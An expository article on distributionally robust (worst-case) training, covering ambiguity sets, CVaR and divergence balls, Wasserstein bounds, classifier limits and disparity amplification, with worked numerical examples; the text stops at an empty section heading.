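# Does training on worst-case input distributions make models safer when deployment differs from training?

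## What worst-case training is and when it can help

Worst-case training, or distributionally robust optimization (DRO), is a way of choosing a statistical or machine-learning model when the conditions of use may differ from those behind the training data. The developer picks a set of probability distributions that the model might encounter and minimizes the loss under the worst of them, whereas ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the data at hand. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand.

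A model can perform worse in deployment than it did in development. The Epic Sepsis Model, deployed in hundreds of US hospitals, scores inpatients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that at one large academic center, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18 percent of all hospitalizations. Its area under the curve, the chance that it ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* reports that a widely deployed proprietary sepsis model did substantially worse under outside evaluation than in its development reports. Patient populations, devices, documentation systems and treatment routines vary between hospitals, and a change in any of them can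 degrade a model's performance.

### Ordinary training and deployment shift

Let $z = (x, y)$ stand for one case, where $x$ is the input, such as a patient's measurements, and $y$ is the outcome. A loss $\ell(\theta; z)$ scores how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on that case. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the $n$ training cases:

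$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; z_i).$$

If the training cases are independent draws from a distribution $P$, and the cases in use also come from $P$, this average is a reasonable estimate of the loss in use and improves as $n$ grows. This reasoning no longer applies when the cases in use come from a different distribution $T$, a difference called a deployment shift.

Any distribution over cases splits into two factors, $P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$, and a shift can change either one. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. For example, a hospital's patients may get older while a given set of measurements still carries the same risk. Under concept shift, the relation itself changes. If one hospital orders a blood test only for patients who already look very ill and another orders it for everybody,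 the presence of that test in a patient's record is a sign of severe illness only at the first hospital.

*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of six studies, includes a probable example of covariate shift. One image classifier detected 85 percent of true cases in its developers' data and 86 percent in a new cohort of older trauma patients, but the share of unaffected patients it correctly identified fell from 94 to 70 percent. The review tentatively attributes the drop to older anatomy or poorer scans.

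The two kinds of shift can reduce accuracy by similar amounts and still call for different remedies. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on Californian census records to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. Its accuracy was 81.7 percent in California and 71.4 percent in Puerto Rico, and their decomposition attributed 89 percent of the drop to concept shift. When they built a shift within California, from mostly young people to mostly older ones, accuracy fell by 11.2 points, and concept shift accounted for none of the drop. They suspect that missing variables cause most concept shift in such tables, since local economic conditions affect income and the records omit them. Concept shift is less likely with photographs, because the person who labels a photograph works from the same pixels as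 the model. Where the same input calls for different answers in two places, a model may have to do worse in one to do well in the other, and no training method removes that limit.

### The objective

Worst-case training replaces the single training distribution with an ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}$, the set of distributions that training defends against, and solves

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; Z)].$$

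The inner maximum is each candidate model's expected loss under the distribution in the set on which that model does worst. The outer minimum selects the model with the lowest such loss.

Worst-case training can pick a different model than ordinary training does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 percent of training cases are easy and 10 percent are hard. Model A has a loss of 0.1 on easy cases and 0.9 on hard ones, while model B has 0.2 and 0.4. On the training mix, A averages 0.18 and B averages 0.22, so ordinary training picks A. Now let the ambiguity set contain every mix with up to 30 percent hard cases. Both models do worst at 30 percent, where A averages 0.34 and B averages 0.26, so worst-case training picks B. The two models have the same average loss when one case in six is hard.

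The effect of worst-case training depends on the size of the ambiguity set. Worst-case training is the same as ordinary training when the set contains only the training distribution. If the set contains every distribution over the possible inputs, the worst one puts all the probability on the single most damaging input. Kuhn and colleagues call this problem robust optimization and describe it as potentially too conservative for practical use. Useful ambiguity sets lie between these extremes, and three families dominate the literature.

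### Three families of ambiguity set

**Divergence balls.** A divergence ball contains every reweighting of the training data within a set statistical distance of it. The weight on a case is its density ratio $q(z)/p(z)$, the number of times more probable the case is under $Q$ than under $P$. A convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$ penalizes weights that differ from one, and the average penalty must be at most $\rho$. The ball covers deployments in which some kinds of case already in the data become more common, without anyone having to specify those kinds in advance. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) describes a limiting version that covers every subpopulation making up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data. The worst-case loss is then the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the share $\alpha$ of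 cases with the highest loss. Because the weights apply to whole input–outcome pairs, the ball also includes some concept shifts. For example, if the data include both high and low earners with the same recorded features, reweighting can change the odds between them.

A ball of this kind excludes anything missing from the data, although Kuhn and colleagues note that balls based on total variation distance can include new points unless the designer forbids it. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) cites a study in which an AI weather model trained without the strongest tropical cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms. Reweighting the remaining storms could not have added the missing ones. A generative model might add them, since the paper's own storm generator produced events in the range that its developers had withheld. Not all AI weather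 models fail this way. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues found that the AI model FGN predicted storm location better than the European forecasting centre's physics-based system for about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025, although it still tended to underestimate peak winds.

**Mixtures of named groups.** The developer divides the data into groups, such as hospitals or age bands, and the set contains every mixture $Q = \sum_g w_g P_g$ with non-negative weights that sum to one. The expected loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can never exceed the largest of them. Minimizing the worst case therefore means minimizing the loss of the worst group, a method known as group DRO. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) likewise notes that assuming deployment will be a mixture of the training domains leads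 to an instance of worst-case training. The set covers any change in group sizes, even if a group grows from 2 percent of the data to all of it. It does not cover groups that nobody named or changes within a group.

**Wasserstein balls** let probability move to new inputs. Kuhn and colleagues picture two distributions as piles of sand. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where the work for each unit of sand depends on how far it travels. A ball of radius $r$ contains every distribution within distance $r$ of the training distribution. All the training inputs can move a distance $r$, or one in a hundred can move $100r$. So the ball covers slightly blurred scans and measurements a little outside the recorded range, but it leaves out large moves by many inputs at once. Which moves are large depends on how the designer defines distance. If distance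 means difference in pixels, replacing the background of a bird photograph moves it very far from the original, though a person would call it the same bird. Duchi and Namkoong point out that tractable versions of the problem exist only under restrictive conditions.

A designer can also set separate limits on covariate shift and concept shift. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses a set of distributions with one radius for each, and reports that earlier work of this type had not modeled concept shift explicitly.

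### What the guarantee covers

If the deployment distribution $T$ lies in the ambiguity set, then for the trained model $\hat\theta$

$$\mathbb{E}_T[\ell(\hat\theta; Z)] \;\le\; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\hat\theta; Z)].$$

The bound holds because the maximum over a set is at least as large as the value at any member. Worst-case training finds a model in the class with the smallest such bound. In the example with easy and hard cases, model B's loss is at most 0.26 as long as no more than 30 percent of the cases are hard.

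The inequality limits the loss only for distributions inside the set. With 50 percent hard cases, which is outside the set, B's loss is 0.30, above the ceiling. That is still lower than A's 0.50, but the guarantee doesn't ensure this. Even inside the set, the ceiling may be too high to be useful. If the set is too wide, or the inputs contain too little information about the outcome, the best achievable worst-case loss may be close to that of random guessing. A model can then meet the guarantee and still be nearly worthless in deployment.

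Even inside the set, worst-case training can do worse than ordinary training. At 12 percent hard cases, A's loss is 0.196 and B's is 0.224. Duchi and Namkoong state that their method is not guaranteed to improve performance on shifts other than the worst one. In one simulation, they trained linear classifiers on 100 examples with 10 percent of the labels flipped at random, then rotated the rule that links inputs to labels, which is a concept shift. Ordinary training had the lowest average loss with no rotation, and the most robust version had the lowest under large rotations. Their settings imply that the most robust version's ball, drawn around the true training distribution, reaches a rotation of about 39 degrees, so no theorem guaranteed its lead at wider angles. The data were synthetic and the models tiny, so the result is weak evidence of how often the method helps under real shifts.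 *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* cites a large study on standard multi-domain benchmarks in which no algorithm significantly outperformed carefully implemented ordinary training.

Protection against the worst case also requires more data. In practice, the developer must build the set of distributions around a sample, and estimating the worst case means estimating the rare, high losses that dominate it. For the same most robust version, Duchi and Namkoong's analysis implies that the error shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/3}$, where $n$ is the sample size, instead of the usual $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the error then takes about eight times as much data instead of four.

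### A bound for shifts that the set misses

Deployment will seldom fall neatly inside the set, so a more useful result would say how the loss grows as it falls further outside. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, prove one for Wasserstein balls. They measure excess deployment loss, $R(\hat\theta) = \mathbb{E}_T[\ell(\hat\theta; Z)] - J_T$, where $J_T$ is the lowest loss that any model in the class could reach under $T$. (Later work on agents calls a gap of this kind regret.) They assume that the data and the loss are bounded, and that the loss changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between two cases. For ordinary training, with high probability,

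$$R(\hat\theta_{\text{ordinary}}) \;\le\; L\, W(P, T) \;+\; (J_P - J_T) \;+\; \text{sampling error},$$

and for worst-case training with radius $r$,

$$R(\hat\theta_{\text{worst-case}}) \;\le\; L \min_{Q \in B_r(P)} W(Q, T) \;+\; \Lambda_r \;+\; (J_P - J_T) \;+\; \text{sampling error}.$$

$W(P,T)$ is the Wasserstein distance from the training distribution $P$ to the deployment distribution $T$. The bound for worst-case training includes only the distance from the edge of the ball $B_r(P)$ to $T$, which is zero once the ball is wide enough to contain $T$. However, widening the ball also increases the penalty $\Lambda_r$, which is the amount by which the worst distribution in the ball raises the loss of the model that is best on the training distribution. The remaining terms form a residual that does not depend on the radius. They are $J_P - J_T$, the difference between the best achievable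 losses in training and deployment, and the sampling error, which shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$. Setting $r = 0$ removes the penalty and restores the full distance $W(P,T)$.

For this type of Wasserstein distance, each unit of radius cuts the distance to $T$ by one unit until the ball reaches $T$. This lowers the bound by $L$, while the penalty raises it by at most $L$. So, sampling error aside, the bound for worst-case training is no higher than the bound for ordinary training up to the radius that just covers the shift. The gain over that range is $Lr - \Lambda_r$, which can be zero. Beyond it, only the penalty can grow. In the paper's worked example, all the training data sit at the number 1 and deployment sits at another number $a$. For any radius below 1, the two methods choose the same model, and the bound for worst-case training is never lower than the one for ordinary training. Because these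 are upper bounds on the loss, reducing one does not prove that the loss itself is lower.

The radius that balances distance against penalty depends on the deployment distribution, which the training data do not contain. Li and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to set the radius from training data alone, so they assume partial knowledge of the shift. If the size of the shift is known but its direction is not, setting the radius to that size makes the distance term zero and leaves only the penalty and the residual.

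In their simulations, worst-case training could do worse than ordinary training when the assumed shift was wrong. In one, a seller stocked two products, and running out of product 2 was the more expensive mistake, so worst-case training ordered extra units of it. That helped when demand rose mainly for product 2. When demand rose mainly for product 1, worst-case training did increasingly worse than ordinary training as the assumed shift grew far beyond the true one. The simulation had to restrict the set of possible demand distributions to bell-shaped ones with a shifted mean, because with an unrestricted Wasserstein ball this problem has the same solution as ordinary training. In another simulation, ten stores could buy stock early at 5 a unit or in an emergency at 30. When the radius was set too large, worst-case training led to overbuying and substantially higher costs than ordinary training.

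Duchi and Namkoong offer two rules of thumb for choosing settings when using divergence balls. One is to sort the training data by outcome, cut it into five groups, and keep the settings that do best on the worst held-out group. The other is to tune on a small extra dataset from a population known to fare badly. Both worked in their simulations. But each still relies on a guess about the shift, and Duchi and Namkoong say explicitly that the formal guarantee covers only distributions in the chosen ball.

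### What counts as safer

Here, a safer model is one with lower loss or fewer harmful acts in deployment, especially in the groups and rare cases where failures occur. A good overall average can hide poor performance in these cases. For example, tropical cyclones occupy about 0.5 percent of grid points in global climate simulations, so they barely affect a global weather score. When Chalumeau and colleagues compared two AI weather models, GenCast and FourCastNet 3, the global scores differed by about 1 percent. GenCast was 3 to 5 percent better around cyclones, but at short and intermediate range it underestimated peak winds, which people need to know when deciding whether to evacuate a coast, by more than FourCastNet 3 did.

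The definition does not specify who may end up worse off. In the earlier example, Model B is safer for the one person in ten whose case is hard, cutting their loss from 0.9 to 0.4, but it doubles the loss for the other nine from 0.1 to 0.2.

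## Why tail risk and adversarial reweighting are the same objective

In the example with easy and hard cases, model A's worst-case loss was 0.34 when deployment could contain up to 30 percent hard cases. Its average loss over the worst third of the training cases is also 0.34. That third contains all the hard cases, which are a tenth of the data, and the rest of it is easy cases. More generally, if an imaginary adversary chooses the deployment distribution and can multiply the probability of any case by at most $1/\alpha$, the highest expected loss it can cause is the average loss over the worst share $\alpha$ of the training cases. In the example, going from 10 to 30 percent hard cases multiplies their probability by 3, so $\alpha$ is one third.

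### The average over the worst cases

This average is the CVaR introduced earlier, which comes from finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) used it to choose investment portfolios in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*. The more popular measure was value at risk, the smallest limit that losses have a set probability, such as 95 percent, of staying within.

If a model has losses 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 6 on ten equally likely inputs, its mean loss is 1.4. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the worst share is the two inputs with losses 3 and 6, so CVaR is (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5. Value at risk is 2, because eight of the ten losses are 2 or less. If the largest loss rose from 6 to 60, value at risk would still be 2, but CVaR would rise to 31.5.

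Sometimes the cut falls in the middle of an input. At $\alpha = 0.25$, the worst quarter is two and a half inputs, so CVaR gives half weight to the input with loss 2, and the result is (6 + 3 + 1)/2.5 = 4. The 1999 paper avoided this complication by assuming a smooth distribution of losses. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to discrete losses, such as those on a finite training set.

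Computing CVaR from its definition means finding the cutoff first, and the cutoff moves whenever the model changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev's main result removes that step. Write $\ell$ for the loss on a random case from the training distribution $P$, and $(t)_+$ for $t$ when it is positive and zero otherwise. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell) \;=\; \min_{\eta}\;\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

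To see why, suppose that no two cases tie and raise $\eta$ slightly. The first term rises by the same amount. In the second term, every loss above $\eta$ now exceeds it by a little less, so the slope of the whole expression is

$$1 - \frac{P(\ell > \eta)}{\alpha}.$$

The slope is negative while more than a share $\alpha$ of cases lie above $\eta$, and positive once fewer do. The minimum is therefore at the value $\eta^*$ that exactly a share $\alpha$ of cases exceed, and there the expression equals

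$$\eta^* + \frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\alpha\,\big(\mathbb{E}_P[\ell \mid \ell > \eta^*] - \eta^*\big) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_P[\ell \mid \ell > \eta^*].$$

In the ten-input example with $\eta = 2$, the excesses are 1 and 4, which average 0.5 over the ten inputs, so the objective is 2 + 5 × 0.5 = 4.5. Any $\eta$ between 2 and 3 gives the same value. Setting $\eta$ to 1 or 4 gives 5.

A developer can minimize over the model's parameters $\theta$ and the extra number $\eta$ together, without sorting the losses. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that if the loss is convex in $\theta$, the joint problem is convex too, so any local minimum is also a global one.

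### The same number as a worst case

The adversary chooses a distribution $Q$ by assigning each case a density ratio $w = q/p$. The ratios must be non-negative, average one under $P$, and stay at or below $1/\alpha$. The expected loss under $Q$ is $\mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell]$. For any permitted $w$ and any number $\eta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell] \;=\; \eta + \mathbb{E}_P[w(\ell-\eta)] \;\le\; \eta + \mathbb{E}_P[w(\ell-\eta)_+] \;\le\; \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\eta)_+].$$

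The equality holds because the weights average to one. The first inequality drops the negative terms, and the second replaces each weight with its cap. So the adversary cannot raise the weighted average loss above the expression in the CVaR formula, whatever the value of $\eta$.

The adversary can also reach that ceiling. Set $\eta = \eta^*$, put the full weight $1/\alpha$ on every case with a loss above $\eta^*$, and put zero on every case below it. Cases tied at $\eta^*$ get whatever weight brings the average to one. Both inequalities then become equalities, and

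$$\max_{Q:\; q/p \,\le\, 1/\alpha} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;=\; \min_\eta \Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\eta)_+]\Big\} \;=\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell).$$

With ten inputs and $\alpha = 0.2$, the cap is 5, so no input can have a probability above 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The adversary puts 0.5 on each of the two worst inputs and gets 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.5.

Suppose a second model has a loss of 2 on every input, so its mean and CVaR are both 2. Its mean is worse than the first model's 1.4, but its CVaR is better than the first model's 4.5. Ordinary training therefore picks the first model, while worst-case training picks the second. The two models have equal CVaR at $\alpha = 0.7$, and the second has the lower CVaR at any smaller $\alpha$.

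Minimizing average loss and minimizing worst-case loss sometimes favor the same model. Duchi and Namkoong show that this happens when, for every threshold, one model's loss is at least as likely as any other model's to stay below it. Linear regression meets this condition when the true relation is linear and the noise is symmetric with a single peak. With unlimited data, both methods then find the same line, but with limited data the worst-case version may estimate it less precisely. Worst-case training can change the choice of model only when doing better on some cases means doing worse on others.

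### Which measures of risk are worst cases

The equivalence extends well beyond CVaR. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that a sensible measure of financial risk should have, and called measures with those properties coherent. *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Rockafellar, 2007) states a version for costs. In this version, a constant cost has a risk equal to itself, mixing two costs never raises risk above the same mixture of their risks, a cost that is never higher than another has no higher risk, and doubling a cost doubles its risk. The only other requirement is a technical condition on limits.

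A risk measure meets these conditions exactly when it equals the highest expected loss over some closed, convex set of reweightings of $P$, and that set is unique. Choosing a coherent risk measure therefore means choosing an ambiguity set.

Some familiar risk measures have no such set. Value at risk fails the condition on mixing. The mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation can be higher for one loss than for another, even when the first loss is never higher than the second. For example, a loss that is usually 0 but has a 10 percent chance of being −10, which is a gain, is never higher than a loss that is always 0. But it has mean −1 and standard deviation 3, so its mean plus one standard deviation is 2, compared with 0 for the constant loss.

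### Groups that nobody has named

Suppose a group makes up a share $\beta \ge \alpha$ of the training distribution. Restricting the distribution to that group multiplies each member's probability by $1/\beta$ and sets everyone else's to zero. Since $1/\beta \le 1/\alpha$, the adversary could have chosen this distribution, so the group's average loss is no higher than CVaR.

The argument does not depend on which inputs are in the group, so it also holds for groups that overlap. If a developer reduces CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ to some level, no fifth of the training population has an average loss above that level. Smaller groups can have a higher average loss. In the ten-input example, the input with loss 6 is a group with a share of 0.1, and its loss exceeds 4.5.

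The bound can also be far from tight, because the worst 20 percent of cases may have nothing in common except a high loss. Suppose the ten inputs belong to five pairs of similar people, and the inputs with losses 6 and 3 are in different pairs, each with a partner whose loss is 0. The worst pair then averages 3, while the CVaR is 4.5. Training on CVaR may therefore give up average performance to protect a combination of cases that will never occur together in deployment. It will also concentrate on mislabelled examples, which tend to have high losses.

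CVaR training can reduce a minority's error while increasing the majority's. Duchi and Namkoong consider a model that must predict one number for everybody under squared error, when each group's outcomes scatter around a different center. Ordinary training predicts the average of the centers, weighted by group size. As $\alpha$ falls toward zero, CVaR training approaches the point that minimizes the distance to the farthest center, without using group labels. If 90 percent of people have a center at 0 and 10 percent at 10, ordinary training predicts 1, while CVaR training approaches 5. In that limit, the prediction's distance from the minority's center falls from 9 to 5, and its distance from the majority's center rises from 1 to 5.

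### Chi-square and KL balls

CVaR caps each weight separately. A divergence ball instead gives the adversary a total budget: the average penalty $\mathbb{E}_P[f(w)]$ may not exceed the radius $\rho$. The worst-case loss again has a second form. Attach a price $\lambda \ge 0$ to the budget and a price $\eta$ to the requirement that the weights average one. The adversary's problem becomes to maximize

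$$\mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell] - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_P[f(w)]-\rho\big) - \eta\big(\mathbb{E}_P[w]-1\big) \;=\; \eta + \lambda\rho + \mathbb{E}_P\big[w(\ell-\eta) - \lambda f(w)\big].$$

Each case now has its own small problem, with the solution $\lambda f^*\big((\ell-\eta)/\lambda\big)$, where $f^*(s) = \max_t\{st - f(t)\}$. Choosing the prices that make the total smallest gives the formula that Duchi and Namkoong build on:

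$$\max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;=\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0,\;\eta}\Big\{\eta + \lambda\rho + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P\Big[f^*\Big(\frac{\ell-\eta}{\lambda}\Big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

If $f$ is zero for weights up to $1/\alpha$ and infinite beyond that, the expression reduces to the CVaR formula.

For the chi-square ball, $f(w) = \tfrac12(w-1)^2$. Minimizing over $\lambda$ leaves

$$\max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;=\; \min_\eta\Big\{\eta + \sqrt{1+2\rho}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]}\Big\}.$$

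Losses below the cutoff $\eta$ get no weight. Above it, weight grows in proportion to the excess, whereas CVaR gives every case above its cutoff the same weight. A larger radius raises the cutoff, so fewer cases count and the worst ones count for more. For the ten inputs, the formula gives these values:

| Radius $\rho$ | Worst-case loss | Inputs with any weight | Probability on the worst input |
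|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 3.20 | 10 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 3.94 | 6 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 4.87 | 3 | 0.66 |
| 4.5 or more | 6.00 | 1 | 1.00 |

As long as every input keeps some weight, the worst-case loss is the mean plus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard deviations. Here the mean is 1.4 and the standard deviation is 1.8, so a radius of $\rho = 0.5$ gives 1.4 + 1.8 = 3.2. At larger radii this formula would require negative weights, which the ball excludes. This is why the chi-square worst case is coherent even though the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation is not.

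Duchi and Namkoong fitted linear models to 2,000 simulated cases in which the effect of one feature changed when its value was in the top 5 percent. As they increased the radius, the 90th percentile of the loss fell and the average loss rose slightly.

The radius needed to protect groups depends on how small they are. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves that if the smallest group has share $\alpha$, the worst group's loss is at most $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$, which in turn is at most the chi-square worst case with radius $\tfrac12(1/\alpha-1)^2$. For $\alpha = 0.2$ that radius is 8, which in the ten-input example lets the adversary put all the weight on one input. A smaller radius is enough, because weights that average one and never exceed $1/\alpha$ have a mean square of at most $1/\alpha$. Their chi-square divergence is therefore at most $\tfrac12(1/\alpha-1)$, or 2 when $\alpha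 = 0.2$. The table gives a worst-case loss of 4.87 at that radius, close to the CVaR of 4.5. A developer who uses the larger radius trains to protect much smaller groups than intended.

For the Kullback–Leibler (KL) ball, $f(w) = w\log w - w + 1$, and minimizing over $\eta$ gives

$$\max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;=\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\Big\{\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big] + \lambda\rho\Big\}.$$

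The adversary's weights are now proportional to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$, so they grow exponentially with loss, and no input's weight falls to zero. At a radius of about 0.70, the best $\lambda$ for the ten inputs is 2, so the worst input gets about 20 times the weight of an input with zero loss, and the worst-case loss is 3.98. When losses have no upper limit, the exponential weighting can make the worst-case loss infinite even though the mean loss is finite.

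All these objectives are related to CVaR. Duchi and Namkoong note that the worst case over any such ball equals the maximum over a family of mixtures of CVaRs at different levels. In that sense, a divergence ball protects subpopulations of several sizes at once, though they say it is difficult to determine exactly which sizes correspond to a given radius.

### Training with mini-batches

Developers train large models on mini-batches, small random samples of the training data, because going through the whole dataset for every update takes too much computation. This works in ordinary training because the gradient on a random batch is correct on average. It is harder in worst-case training because the right weight on a case depends on the losses of all the others.

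*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) analyzes a simple approximation. Each training step draws a batch, computes its losses, finds the worst-case weights within that batch, and updates the model with the weighted gradient. For CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ and a batch of 50, this means averaging the gradients of the 10 cases with the highest losses.

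The approximation is biased toward ordinary training. If each batch contains one case, the adversary has nothing to reweight, and the average over batches is the mean loss. For bounded losses and a batch of size $n$, Levy and colleagues prove that the method understates CVaR by at most an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$. In their experiments with linear models on handwritten and typed digits and on ImageNet photographs, the error was negligible even with batches as small as 10. Their methods needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient evaluations than methods that used the full dataset at every step.

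Small values of $\alpha$ still require a lot of computation, because the number of gradient evaluations needed to reach a given accuracy grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$. Levy and colleagues prove that no method that samples cases in this way can avoid this growth in general. Intuitively, most cases in each batch provide little information about a small tail. Levy and colleagues' guarantees assume convex losses, which deep neural networks do not have.

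### Inputs the training distribution cannot produce

Reweighting cannot add an input that has probability zero under $P$, as with the missing Category 5 storms. Two models that differ only on such inputs have the same CVaR at every $\alpha$ and the same worst-case loss over every divergence ball of this type, even if one of them fails completely on a new kind of input.

The gap is wider in practice than in theory, because training reweights a finite sample and not the distribution behind it. If one case in a thousand is of some rare type, a sample of 100 cases has about a 90 percent chance of containing none of that type.

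The same mathematics applies when the randomness comes from the outputs a language model samples rather than from its inputs. Here too, the adversary can only reweight outputs that the model has some chance of producing.

### Error rates keep almost the same ranking

The second limit applies to classifiers. People usually judge these by their error rate, which is the average of the 0–1 loss: 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If a classifier has error rate $e$, the adversary puts as much weight as it can on the wrong answers, and

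$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \;=\; \min\!\Big(1,\; \frac{e}{\alpha}\Big).$$

At $\alpha = 0.2$, error rates of 5 and 10 percent become 25 and 50 percent, and every error rate of 20 percent or more becomes 100 percent. The models keep the same order, except that those at 100 percent tie.

The formula does not account for who suffers the errors. Suppose two classifiers each have an error rate of 10 percent, but one spreads its errors evenly over the population and the other is wrong about every member of a minority that makes up 10 percent of it. Most people would call the second less safe, but both have a CVaR of 0.5. For the even classifier, the adversary builds a "subpopulation" from the mistakes and fills the rest with correct answers.

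Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that the same holds for divergence balls in general. Under 0–1 loss, classifiers rank in exactly the same order by worst-case error rate as by ordinary error rate, until the worst-case rate reaches 1. A developer who tunes a classifier by its worst-case error rate over such a ball will therefore choose the settings that minimize the ordinary error rate.

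Developers rarely train on 0–1 loss, because it changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient. They instead use a smooth substitute, such as the logistic loss, which also depends on how confident the model is. Hu and colleagues prove two results about common substitutes. First, with unlimited data and a model class that can represent any function, some solution of worst-case training makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. Second, for any differentiable model with a single numerical output, a solution of worst-case training is also a solution (strictly, a stationary point) of ordinary training with a loss that penalizes large mistakes more heavily. They conclude that worst-case training does not in general produce classifiers that are robust to distribution shift.

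The conclusion is fair as a warning, but the theorem rules out only a guarantee of lower error rates, not an improvement. Under the second result, when a model is too simple to fit every case, a steeper loss can change which cases it gets right, and the change may or may not suit the deployment distribution. The theorem also doesn't contradict Duchi and Namkoong's simulation with a rotated labelling rule, in which worst-case training did better at wide angles. They scored the models by hinge loss, a substitute for error rate, so their result doesn't show that the models made fewer mistakes. This mismatch doesn't arise in ordinary regression, where developers train and test with the same loss.

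Hu and colleagues found little benefit from worst-case training for classifiers. They trained linear classifiers on eight datasets, using a KL ball of radius 0.5. Averaged over 50 random splits, plain worst-case training had a higher ordinary error rate than ordinary training on all eight, though by only 0.1 points on one. When they measured error under the worst change in class proportions, plain worst-case training did better on two datasets, tied on one and did worse on five.

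The remedy is to restrict the adversary. The developer sorts the data into groups, and the adversary must give every case in a group the same weight, so it can no longer single out the cases the model gets wrong. When the groups were the classes, this version had a lower error rate under the worst change in class proportions on seven of the eight datasets. In predicting income from census data, that rate fell from 30.4 percent with ordinary training to 19.1 percent, while the ordinary error rate rose from 15.3 to 18.7 percent. The test used the same groups, divergence and radius as the training, so it shows what the method can do when the developer has guessed the shift correctly.

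## Protecting users whom nobody has labelled

A developer can sort data into groups only if they know who belongs to which group. The operator of a speech recognizer usually doesn't know its users' accents, or even which accents the model handles badly. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) studied what happens when such a service retrains on its own users' data. Badly served users leave, so the next training set contains fewer people like them, and the next model serves such people even worse. They call this disparity amplification.

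### How a minority shrinks away

Let $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ be the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, and $R_k^{(t)}$ their average loss under the current model. A decreasing function $\nu$ gives the fraction of users who stay at a given loss, and $b_k$ new users arrive each round:

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(R_k^{(t)}\big) + b_k.$$

The operator trains the next model on whoever is left, so ordinary training weights each group by its current share of users.

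Suppose $K$ groups start out equal in size and equally well served, and chance then gives one of them slightly more users. Part of that gap carries over to the next round with the users who stay. The retrained model also shifts toward the larger group, which lowers that group's loss and raises the others'. Rearranged, Hashimoto and colleagues' condition for the gap to grow is

$$\nu(R) + \frac{|\nu'(R)|}{K}\, s \;>\; 1.$$

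The left side is the factor that multiplies a small gap each round. The number $s$ measures how strongly the groups compete for the model. It is the largest eigenvalue of $\nabla L\, H^{-1} \nabla L^\top$, where the rows of $\nabla L$ are the gradients of each group's loss and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss.

In their simplest example, a model must predict one number for two groups, one with a true value of −1 and the other with a true value of 1. The loss is the squared error, and a group with average loss $R$ keeps a fraction $e^{-R}$ of its members each round. When the groups are equal in size, the model predicts 0, everyone has a loss of 1, and 37 percent stay. Here $s = 4$, so the factor is $3/e \approx 1.10$ and a small gap between the groups' sizes grows by about 10 percent a round. The prediction drifts toward the larger group's value, where the smaller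 group's loss is 4 and fewer than 2 percent of its members stay. New members keep joining the smaller group, but its share of the training data falls toward zero.

The outcome is worse with absolute error, because ordinary training then predicts the median. The median jumps to the larger group's value as soon as the groups differ in size, so no retention function can keep the groups equal in size.

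### A ball that contains every sizeable group

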